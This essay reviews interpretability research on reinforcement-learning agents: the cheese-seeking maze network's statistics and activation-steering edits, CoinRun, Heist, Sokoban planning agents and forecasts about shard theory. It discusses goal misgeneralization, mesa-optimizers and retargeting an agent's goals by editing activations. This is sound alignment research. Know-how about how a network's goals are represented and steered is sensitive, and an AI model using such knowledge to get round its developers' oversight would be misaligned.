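In March 2023 the group published a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that the mouse gets the cheese from a weighted sum of maze features:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The researchers started with 11 features, mostly distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner, each measured both in steps and in a straight line. They kept the four whose removal made the predictions worse. They fitted the model on 8,000 random mazes and tested it on 2,000 others, where it predicted the agent's choice correctly 83.3% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been correct 69.1% of the time.

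To see what a coefficient means, start from that 69.1%. The odds are 0.691/0.309, or about 2.24, and their logarithm is 0.805. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is −0.623, so raising that distance by one unit lowers the logarithm to 0.182. This corresponds to a probability of 54.5%. The same calculation for each of the four features gives:

| Distance | Coefficient | Chance of cheese after a one-unit increase from 69.1% |
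|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | 54.5% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −1.084 | 43.1% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 | 12.1% |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 region, straight line | +1.326 | 89.4% |

One unit is probably one standard deviation. It is very unlikely to be one tile, because the coefficients in the group's later regression would then imply that a mouse five tiles from the cheese almost never gets it.

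The first three coefficients had the signs the group expected. The effect of straight-line distance remained after they accounted for steps, so shard theory seemed to have passed its test. The fourth coefficient's sign confused them. They had assumed that a decision square far from the corner would resemble the training situations less and so weaken the pull of the cheese. One reader suggested that the mouse was saving effort, since a distant corner makes nearby cheese more worthwhile by comparison. The discounting condition implies the same thing, because a larger *m* makes the corner worth less. If this coefficient had been reliable, it would have been evidence against the group's shard-based reasoning and for a discounting mouse.

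### Dan Braun's objection

Another reader, Dan Braun, warned the group that the coefficients of correlated features can be misleading, even in their signs. The step distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so few mazes show which one the mouse responds to.

Peli and Alex Turner reanalyzed the mouse's behavior in April 2023, in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*. They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square. It got the cheese in 71.4% of these, which is the new baseline. They then calculated variance inflation factors, which measure how much correlation with the other features increases the uncertainty of a coefficient:

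VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

Here *R*² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict. A factor above 4 is a common warning sign. The cheese's distance to the corner had a factor of 1.05, but the two distances from the decision square to the cheese had factors of 4.64 (steps) and 4.66 (straight line). Almost all of this comes from their correlation of 0.886 with each other, which alone gives a factor of 1/(1 − 0.886²) = 4.65. The correlation makes the standard errors of these two coefficients a little more than twice as large as they would otherwise be.

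None of the four distances between the decision square and the corner predicted the mouse's choices better than the baseline when used alone. Peli and Turner concluded that the feature's unexpected positive coefficient was a statistical artifact. When they combined the six features that did beat the baseline, only the other three features from the March regression kept the sign they had when used alone.

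They then dropped features one at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| Steps to cheese and straight line to cheese | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner and steps to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner and straight line to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

The cheese's distance to the corner clearly matters. Adding either the straight-line distance or the number of steps to the cheese then makes predictions much more accurate, but adding the other as well hardly helps. When the other two measures are already included, straight-line distance adds 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes, and steps add 0.5 points.

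The case for steps is stronger because it also rests on experiments. Peli and Turner edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, and the mouse reliably became less likely to head for the cheese. They looked at the first move from the decision square rather than whether the mouse eventually reached the cheese. This was sensible because the mouse picks its moves partly at random, so a long path gives it more chances to go astray even if its preferences are unaffected. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

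The strongest evidence against the straight-line effect came from a second batch of 10,000 runs. Dropping straight-line distance from the three features did not reduce accuracy in that batch, although the group's other results held up. Peli and Turner were very confident in the effects of steps and of the cheese's distance to the corner, but described the evidence for the straight-line effect as weak. Turner said that he should not have made it a headline result in the original post.

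Accuracy is a coarse measure. A feature that lowers the chance that the agent gets the cheese from 90% to 60% in some maze does not change the best guess, so it adds nothing to accuracy. Peli and Turner suspected the effect would be clearer in the probabilities the network gives to each move around the decision square, but collecting those would have taken considerably more work.

### What the October 2023 paper says

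The group's paper, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, draws a stronger conclusion from the April data. Its main text states that straight-line distance predicts the mouse's behavior even after controlling for steps, and concludes that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of it. An appendix says only that the group suspects both distances matter. It also reports that the conclusions held on a second set of 10,000 mazes, but doesn't mention that straight-line distance had added nothing in the second batch described in April. Anyone who reads only the paper will overestimate this effect.

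In the six-feature regression, the straight-line coefficient is −0.523 in the April analysis but 0.523 in the paper. The paper is probably missing a minus sign, since it says that the coefficient never changed sign.

The appendix adds a check on 13 networks, trained with corner regions from 3×3 to 15×15 and tested on about 550 mazes each. The coefficients for steps and for the cheese's distance to the corner are negative in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese is negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, and two of the nine negative values are within 0.05 of zero. The regression includes a penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and 550 mazes is a small sample, so the zeros do not rule out an effect. Nine negative values against one positive suggest a real effect, but steps and straight-line distance are so closely correlated that the regression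 could attribute some of the influence of steps to straight-line distance.

The paper also argues that the network pursues "context-dependent goals" rather than choosing at random, because maze features predict whether the mouse gets the cheese. This evidence rules out very little, since maze features would also predict the choices of a discounting mouse with two fixed values, which would go for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

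### What else could produce the distance effects

Even if the straight-line effect is real, it could come from the kind of network the group studied. In a convolutional network, each layer before the last few combines information only from neighboring parts of the image, so information about the cheese spreads through walls as easily as along corridors. To count steps, the network would have to trace the corridors over many layers. A network of this kind that was trying to maximize discounted reward would probably misjudge some paths, and cheese that was close on the screen might well influence it more. Turner told a reader that search is very awkward to represent in such networks, and that he thought an explicit path-finding algorithm was basically ruled out without a substantial change of architecture.

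This weakens the prediction considerably. Someone who believes in consequentialist agents but knows how convolutional networks work should also expect some straight-line effect, so the likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than the discounting formula suggests. Turner gave some evidence that the network was good enough at its task, since a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training. This does not rescue the prediction, because success in the top-right region does not require accurate path lengths across the whole maze.

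The cheese's distance to the corner is a more serious problem for the simple discounting mouse. It has the strongest effect and is also a straight-line distance, and the formula gives it no effect once we know the number of steps to each goal. In one of the group's mazes, the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner. Shard theory explains this as a cheese shard that is more active where the mouse used to find cheese. But the group chose this feature after watching videos of the mouse, so its success was not a prediction in the same sense. An ordinary account of out-of-distribution generalization fits as well, since the network never saw cheese in the rest of the maze during training and so was never trained to respond strongly to it there.

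The utility function that Peli and Turner suggested may also explain this effect. It gives the mouse a gain on every turn for being near the corner, plus a constant amount for every turn it expects to spend on the cheese's tile. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain per turn is 1 divided by the distance to the corner, plus 0.6 on the cheese's tile, and that the best tile without cheese is 1 tile from the corner. Staying there is worth 1 per turn. Cheese 2 tiles from the corner is worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the mouse may leave for it, but cheese 10 tiles from the corner is worth only 0.7. With discounting, the number of steps to the cheese also matters.

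This utility function accounts for both well-supported effects. It leaves out the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese, but the evidence that this distance affects the mouse's choices is weak. Peli and Turner were somewhat skeptical that such a function would predict those choices well, and thought that any successful one might be so contrived that shards would give a shorter description. They did not fit it to the data, so we don't know whether they were right.

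The regression cannot show which theory is right, because a weighted sum of distances could represent either the relative strength of two shards or the difference in utility between two destinations. Brown and Young use the same logistic formula to define coherent preferences, with the difference between two objects' scores in place of the weighted sum. If the mouse had one fixed score for cheese and another for the corner, the formula would give the same prediction in every maze and be right 71.4% of the time. Including the distances raises the accuracy to 82.4%, so the mouse's preferences depend on the situation, which both theories can allow for.

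### Would the mouse change its mind?

Peli and Turner also weakly suspected that the mouse was dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its priorities within a single maze change as it moves, in a way that no fixed objective explains. This would be evidence for shards, because a new location can activate a different shard. It would be harder to reconcile with the consequentialist description.

An agent can appear to change its mind while its objective stays the same. For example, a mouse with γ = 0.9 might value the cheese at 10 and the corner at 16. At the decision square, the cheese is 4 steps away and the corner is 8, so their discounted values are 6.56 and 6.89, and the mouse goes to the corner. One step down the path to the cheese, the distances are 3 and 9 and the discounted values are 7.29 and 6.20, so it goes for the cheese. The group's plots show several mazes in which the mouse goes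 for the cheese from nearby tiles and toward the corner from everywhere else, and a consistent agent could do that.

A mouse that chose the path to the cheese and then turned back toward the corner would be better evidence. Each step along that path brings the mouse closer to the cheese and farther from the corner, so a discounting agent with two fixed values should never turn back. Since the mouse moves partly at random, a fair test would compare its move probabilities at successive tiles rather than single runs. Even then, errors in the network's distance estimates from certain tiles could make the mouse turn back without a change in its goal.

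The regressions cannot test this because they record only one choice per maze. Peli and Turner acknowledged this and said that the group's plots of move probabilities at every tile would be valuable evidence. Nobody seems to have run the test. The October paper includes such plots but does not address the question. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) used empty mazes and deliberately placed cheese to investigate a related idea, that the cheese influences the mouse only within a certain area around it. The discounting mouse in the example above also has such an area.

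## Changing activations inside the maze agent

Turner's group also changed activations inside the network while it ran. This tests what makes the mouse choose the cheese or the corner more directly than regressions on its choices, which can only show what its behavior correlates with. A similar experiment already existed for CoinRun.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a convolutional network that failed only about 1 in 200 CoinRun levels. Each layer produces several grids of activations, called channels, and each channel responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the image. They measured how much the activations in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to the critic's estimate, and summarized these contributions as a few directions in activation space. Several directions corresponded to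 kinds of object, such as coins, enemies moving left, and the buzzsaws that the agent has to dodge.

To blind the agent to an object, they removed its direction from the input to the next layer. If *v* is the direction and *x* is the list of activations at one place in the image, the next layer receives

*x* − (*v·x* / *v·v*) *v*

which is *x* without its component along *v*. They built this subtraction into the network's weights, but the effect is the same as changing the activations at every step. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures:

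| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Unedited, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were selective. The extra collisions with enemies moving right are unsurprising, because enemies can turn around. But the edits only partly blinded the agent. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.83 points, while the buzzsaw edit raised it by 12.39, or 39% as much. Repeating the procedure increased this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

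Hilton and colleagues found readable directions mainly in agents trained on many different levels. Two researchers rated an average of 20% of the features as interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues regard the link between varied training and readable features as highly unproven. If the link holds, the maze agent was a good candidate for the same methods, since Langosco and colleagues had also trained it on 100,000 levels.

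### The cheese vector

The maze network has no memory. At every step it passes an image of the whole maze through 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, which makes 32,768 activations. Turner proposed computing the difference that the cheese makes to them:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

Both runs use the same maze, with the mouse on its starting square in the bottom-left corner. The group then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step, wherever the mouse was. Researchers later applied this approach to language models.

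On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector by definition gives the activations the network has without cheese. For example, if a layer has only two activations, which are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1), and subtracting it from (1, 3) gives back (0, 2). After the mouse has moved, the activations might be (4, 1), and the subtraction gives (3, 0). But the network would not necessarily have computed (3, 0) on that square if there had been no cheese.

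Even so, applying the cheese vector reduced the median probability that the mouse would move toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, and the probability of moving toward the corner rose substantially. A random vector of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent instead, so the cheese vector does something more specific than damage the network.

The group first guessed that the vector carried a general motivation to seek cheese. Adding it should then have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also usually did nothing in another. Peli suggested that subtracting the vector stopped the network from detecting cheese at one particular place. Adding it would then make no difference, because the network could already detect the cheese. This explanation also implied that a vector should transfer between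 mazes with the cheese in the same place, even if the walls were different. The group tested this and found that the vector transferred if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position.

Peli's hypothesis implied a result that nobody had yet seen and that the general-motivation hypothesis did not imply. But both hypotheses came from Turner's group, so the test improved the group's account of the network without comparing shard theory with a rival.

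If subtraction simply hid the cheese, the mouse should behave as it would in the same maze without cheese. It often did, but its moves differed in a few mazes, and *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* treats hiding the cheese as an approximation to what the vector does. One reader noted that subtracting the vector from the image itself would just erase the cheese. The reader expected subtraction to keep working in later layers as long as the network was still decoding the image, and to fail in layers where it had started planning moves. Testing this would have been informative, but the group published results for only one layer.

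Turner also checked the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in corner regions of other sizes. He had avoided looking at these 14 agents beforehand, and gave an 80% probability that the method would clearly work on at least 7 of them. It worked on every agent that went out of its way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the 2×2 region and less clean for the 14×14 one. The agent trained with cheese in the exact corner already ignored cheese before the method was applied.

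### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Peli looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to seek cheese. He and Turner eventually identified eleven such channels by eye.

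If these channels matter only because they carry the position of the cheese, then replacing their values with values from another maze should be harmless as long as the cheese is in the same place in both. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should change the mouse's moves. The group ran both tests in 30 mazes and repeated them on eleven other channels chosen at random. They measured the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves over all the free squares:

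| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position mattered only for the channels that were supposed to track it. But if the hypothesis were exactly right, the 0.88% figure would be close to zero, and it is larger than both figures for the other channels. About 70% of the disruption occurred even when the cheese had not moved. Turner thought these results were a bit weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

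The group had two possible explanations. They may have picked channels that have an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves overall, and averaging over every square may hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* also reports a test at only these decision squares, in 200 mazes. Substituting values from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This is much better evidence that the channels carry the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they also carry something else.

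### Redirecting the mouse

Channel 55 normally has values of around 0.6 at the cheese. When the group set a single activation in it to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. The channel's 16-by-16 grid covers a maze of 25 by 25 tiles, so each activation corresponds to an area about one and a half tiles wide. The group had tuned the value of 5.5 on one maze. It is about nine times the normal value, so the edit probably puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself.

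To measure how well this worked, the group removed the cheese, made each free square the target in turn, and calculated a score from the edited network's move probabilities along the direct path to it:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

*t* is the number of steps, and each *p* is the probability of the correct move at that step. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695.

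These scores are not success rates. A mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.647 at every step completes a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time, though it may recover from a mistake and arrive later. The score also penalizes wrong turns only lightly. If the mouse has a 90% chance of making each of nine moves correctly but only a 1% chance of taking the correct turn at the one junction, it still scores 0.57.

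The scores are more useful for comparing methods. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, even though the group raised each of the eleven to only 1.0. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese, just as the CoinRun agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The mouse was also harder to redirect to squares away from its usual route to the top-right corner. When the group edited the seven most effective channels, the score was about 0.9 for squares on that route and less than 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it.

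### The top-right vector

Peli had noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when the maze had a path to the very corner of the grid. Turner therefore took an ordinary maze, added a corridor leading up to that corner, and subtracted the activations for the ordinary maze from those for the modified one. (The main text of the 2023 paper gives the subtraction in the opposite order, but this is probably a mistake, since the appendix agrees with Turner.)

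Adding this top-right vector sent the mouse to the corner in mazes where it had stopped short. The vector had a small effect at half strength, did not always do much more at five times strength than at normal strength, and ruined the mouse's moves at twenty times strength. Turner could add the top-right vector and subtract the cheese vector at the same time and get both effects. But subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, and he said he did not know why.

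The paper suggests that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. Peli's explanation of the cheese vector may also apply here. The two mazes differ only by a corridor, so adding the vector may make the network respond as if there were a corridor in that part of the image. Subtracting the vector should then have no effect, because there is no corridor there to remove.

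This would also explain a strange result that Turner reports. When he took a top-right vector from a tiny maze and added it in a large one, the mouse went to the middle. The game centers small mazes in the 25-by-25 grid and fills the rest with wall, so the top-right corner of a tiny maze is near the middle of the image.

### A belief or a motivation?

Turner's group described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. One reader asked why they did not see it as the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is the obvious thing that should change when someone moves the cheese.

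The group gave two answers. The first was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a location that normally coincides with the cheese. A motivation has to consist of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations, so a channel that marks the cheese's location can be one of its parts. The second was that different channels seem to start different computations. For example, channels 42 and 88 also mark the cheese, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

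The first answer makes the disagreement partly about words. The second is an empirical claim about what later layers do with the channels, but the reader could accept it and still call the channels beliefs.

Some of the group's results fit the reader's interpretation better. The redirected mouse sometimes ignores the edited location, much as the ordinary mouse ignores real cheese far from the corner. When the group used values from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. One would expect this if the edit changed only where the cheese seemed to be, and not how the mouse responds to cheese in different places. Researchers who later probed the same network in empty mazes could detect cheese in most layers, even though distant cheese hardly affected the mouse's moves. So the network can represent cheese without pursuing it, and whether it pursues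 the cheese must depend on how later layers use the information.

The maze game is poorly suited to settling the question because the mouse uses the cheese's location only to go there. Researchers could train a mouse on mazes with and without a red border, where the border means that the cheese is poisonous, so that it learns to avoid cheese in red-bordered mazes and seek it in the others. They could then look for a channel that tracks the cheese in both kinds of maze, and move its positive values to a new location in a red-bordered maze. The mouse should avoid that location if the channel encodes a belief about where the cheese is, and go there if it encodes an attraction.

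*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?*, which summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an experiment with some of the same advantages. The agent plays Heist, a game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to reach a gem. In the layers that mattered most, the same channels responded to all four objects, but with different strengths.

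In a maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. After the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time and still navigated competently. The number 4.8 contains no information about where anything is, so this looks more like changing a goal than changing a belief about location, but the thesis warns that such an edit may exploit a mechanism the agent doesn't normally use to choose a target. Steering with a vector like the cheese vector was far less effective in Heist, so channels as clear-cut as the cheese channels may occur only in games with a single object to find.

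### What this means for retargeting the search

The dispute matters for "retarget the search", a proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. If a trained system contains a general-purpose search process that takes a goal as an input, developers could find that input and replace it with the goal they want.

If channel 55 is a belief, the maze experiments misled the mouse about the location of the cheese without changing its goals. The reader who raised the objection doubted that such edits could control a smarter agent. An agent that makes complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many ways, and it is hard to think of one that would reliably make it put the red balls in the blue basket. Turner's group agreed that editing beliefs would not scale.

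If channel 55 is part of a motivation, the group changed what the mouse pursued. But Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search needs a single input that holds the goal, and the group found eleven partly redundant channels and signs of others, so a developer would have to find and edit all of them. The group also did not think retargeting the search was very practical for highly capable systems, and said they cared more about how motivations form during training.

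Neither interpretation requires the mouse to search, and Turner considered search very unlikely in a network of this kind. Defenders of Wentworth's proposal can therefore say that the maze agent was not a test of it, since the agent may have had no search to retarget.

### Sokoban agents that plan

Sokoban is a more promising place to look for search. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied DRC, a type of agent that Guez and others introduced in 2019. A DRC network is convolutional, like the maze network, but it keeps a memory from one step to the next and runs its three main layers three times before every move. It solves more levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move.

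Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. Each probe used only the agent's activations at that square, but did far better than a probe given the same square of the board instead.

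The probes let Bush and colleagues watch plans develop. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, the plan at first followed an attractive but impossible route, then switched to a longer one. They also report that they could steer the agent by editing its plans, so the plans influenced its behavior.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found that a DRC network contained a plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. They noticed that the agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute, and they showed that training rewarded this.

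Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of the algorithm in the network's weights. They did not need probes, because individual channels stood for directions. A high value on a square in a "right" channel meant that a box on that square would go right. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the agent choose a different move in 88.1% of cases.

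The network builds a path one square at a time. Some weights extend a path in a straight line, and weaker ones let it turn a corner. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps so that another route can take over. When paths conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. The researchers trained the network only on 10-by-10 boards, but by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, they got it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

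Erik Jenner and others reported related evidence from chess in 2024. They found that the network in the engine Leela Chess Zero represents good moves it could make later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

These findings don't contradict Turner's view of the maze agent. He had said that path-finding would need a substantial change of architecture, and combining a memory with repeated layers is such a change. But the findings do weaken any general doubt that ordinary reinforcement learning produces search. The Sokoban agent is close to what Hubinger and colleagues' framework describes, though whether it is a mesa-optimizer is still debatable. Their definition requires the system to score its options against an objective that it explicitly represents. The network represents the targets and favors paths with strong activations, which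 may or may not meet that requirement.

The Sokoban results are weaker evidence against shard theory, which allows for planning as long as no single objective directs it in every situation. These studies examined agents on the task they had trained for, where any planner would look as if it had one objective. A better test would train a Sokoban agent with the targets always in one corner, as Langosco and colleagues did with the cheese, and then move the targets. Researchers could see whether the plans extended backward from the targets, from the corner, or from one or the other depending on the level.

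### Planning in language models

The evidence about language models is less clear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes some evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, plans ahead over a single line. That is enough to refute the idea that a network trained to predict the next word can only look one word ahead, but it is much less planning than a 50-step plan in Sokoban requires.

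*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) uses the reasoning that language models write out before they answer to reconstruct the moves they considered while playing four-in-a-row. The models looked less far ahead than human players. How far ahead they looked did not help explain how well they played, once the researchers accounted for how many alternatives they considered. In humans, expertise at such games comes mainly from looking further ahead.

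However, written reasoning may be a poor guide to what happens inside the network. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a game with a 3-by-3 board. The model wrote out sensible plans of the form "if I play here, the opponent must play there" and chose optimal moves, but it often described the board wrongly. In one case the board had one O and six empty squares, but the model wrote that there were two Os and one empty square, and still chose an optimal move. The paper concludes that the model was probably responding to features of the prompt instead of searching through moves on an internal board, and that only measuring its activations can settle the question.

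## Forecasts and a proposed bet on the maze agent

Turner's team wrote down private forecasts while it studied the maze agent, and invited the public to make their own less than two weeks before it published its first results in March 2023. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, described the network and its training and asked readers to post their probabilities as comments. He wanted to guard against hindsight bias, the feeling of having known a result all along. He also committed to publishing the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches, because researchers rarely share failures, so readers expect any published method to work.

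The long questionnaire covered how the mouse would behave when the cheese was outside the corner region, which maze features would predict its choices, how easily the team could edit the network's activations, and what kind of goal the network had. Some people answered nearly every question, while others picked a few or wrote their own.

### Five answers about the mouse's goals

In the question closest to the dispute between frameworks, respondents had to divide 100% among three descriptions of the network. It had a "single mesa objective" that it "plans" over "in some reasonable sense", it had several contextually activated goals, or it was something weirder than either. Five people, labeled A to E below, answered publicly. The last column gives their answers to a separate question, the probability that the team would conclude that the policy combined at least two sub-policies, one roughly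 pursuing cheese and another the top-right corner.

| Respondent | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder | Team concludes there are two sub-policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| B | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% | "conclude what you want" |
| C | 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| E | 80% | 15% | 5% | 85% |

A had already talked to the team about its results and tried to answer as if that had not happened.

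A, B, C and D all thought the network was unlikely to have a single objective, so finding that it has none would do little to distinguish between them. A, C and D gave that outcome a 90% probability, while E gave it 20%, so if it is correct, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 against E. It is unclear whether E answered before the team published its results. If E answered afterwards, the answer was a disagreement with the team's conclusions and not a forecast of them.

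E also probably wasn't defending what most people mean by a single objective. E gave an 85% chance that the team would find two sub-policies, and expected the mouse to go to the top-right region, head for the cheese, want to turn back once it left the region, and end up stuck somewhere between the two. That sounds like a mouse with two goals. Perhaps E thought that the team would misread a single objective as two, or that a single objective the mouse plans over can include both the cheese and the corner. The question's terms were too loosely defined to rule out either reading.

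E's reasoning drew on recent work with a network trained on Heist, the game with colored keys. E thought that the Heist network breaks its goal into smaller targets, whereas the maze network could aim at one target and find a path to it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?* gives some reason to doubt that even the Heist agent plans for a single objective. Keys are useful only for opening locks on the way to the gem, yet the agent collected the blue key first in most trials without locks. In its convolutional layers, strongly negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects each object. When the researcher set these activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. A mechanism like this may work well in training without representing the keys as a means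 to the gem. But this was a different network with only five convolutional layers, so the results are little evidence about the maze agent.

### Scoring the answers

A logarithmic score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. If a person gave probability *p* to the description that turns out to be true, the score is

ln(*p*)

The best score is 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, and scores get more negative as *p* falls. A forecaster who assigns equal probability to three options scores ln(1/3), or about −1.10, whichever one is true.

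Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely and reports 60% has an expected score of 0.6 × ln(0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.4) = −0.67. Exaggerating to 90% lowers it to 0.6 × ln(0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.1) = −0.98. The difference between two people's scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so forecasters can be compared with the same arithmetic used to weigh evidence for theories.

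The five respondents' scores depend heavily on which description a judge picks:

| Respondent | If a single objective is true | If several contextual goals are true | If something weirder is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.30 | −0.92 | −0.69 |
| B | −5.30 | At most −5.30 | −0.01 |
| C | −2.30 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| D | −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.36 |
| E | −0.22 | −1.90 | −3.00 |
| Even split | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

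B gave no number for contextual goals, but B's probabilities for the other two answers left at most 0.5% for it. If contextual goals, the description shard theory favors, turn out to be correct, C will be the best forecaster and B by far the worst. If the truth is something weirder, B's forecast will be nearly perfect and C's will be slightly worse than that of a person with no opinion.

### Who decides which description is true?

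In its results post, the team inferred that the network had not learned a single misgeneralizing goal, and noted that recent forecasters had expected this. Turner said in a comment that the team had looked for shards and that he thought it had found them, so by his judgment "several contextual goals" wins.

According to the same results post, however, the team later decided that the mouse's goals were richer than a combination of a cheese goal and a top-right goal. It had expected those two goals, and concluded that it had been wrong to treat mazes where the mouse went somewhere else as exceptions. D, who had given 70% to "something weirder", could reasonably claim that this answer describes the network better than the option the team seemed to favor.

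B's complaint, "conclude what you want", was fair. Two of the questions began with "We will conclude that", so their answers depended on the team's opinion. A person who distrusts shard theory could give a 90% chance that the team would conclude there were two sub-policies and still believe that no such things exist. Forecasting what proponents will say about their own experiment is useful, but it does not test the theory.

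The phrase "in some reasonable sense" caused the same problem for the single objective. Later work on other networks shows what a more definite criterion might include. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides from ICLR 2026, calls a trained planning network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", citing its plans, a transition model (a representation of what each move will lead to) and "sort of a value function". The questionnaire could have required evidence of all three. It would also have needed a rule for borderline cases, because every actor-critic network has some kind of value function, whether or not its moves depend on it.

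### Could the team send the mouse anywhere?

Another question was much closer to being measurable. TurnTrout asked whether editing at most a given share of the activations would let the team easily make the mouse navigate to "a range of maze destinations" in at least 75% of random mazes. Respondents gave separate probabilities for 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

The team's method changed about eleven of the 32,768 activations in one layer, or 0.034%, so the relevant limit is 0.1%. After the results came out, a reader asked how often the method worked for the far corners of the largest mazes. Turner guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but said he had not calculated the rates.

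Whether the answer is yes depends on the meaning of "a range". A generous judge could count destinations near the mouse's usual route, where editing worked well. A strict judge would want the mouse to go to distant parts of the maze too, and would say no. A sixth respondent, F, answered this question but not the one about goals, so the table has six rows:

| Respondent | Probability at the 0.1% limit | Score if yes | Score if no |
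|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| B | 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| C | 20% | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| D | 62% | −0.48 | −0.97 |
| E | 10% | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| F | 30% | −1.20 | −0.36 |

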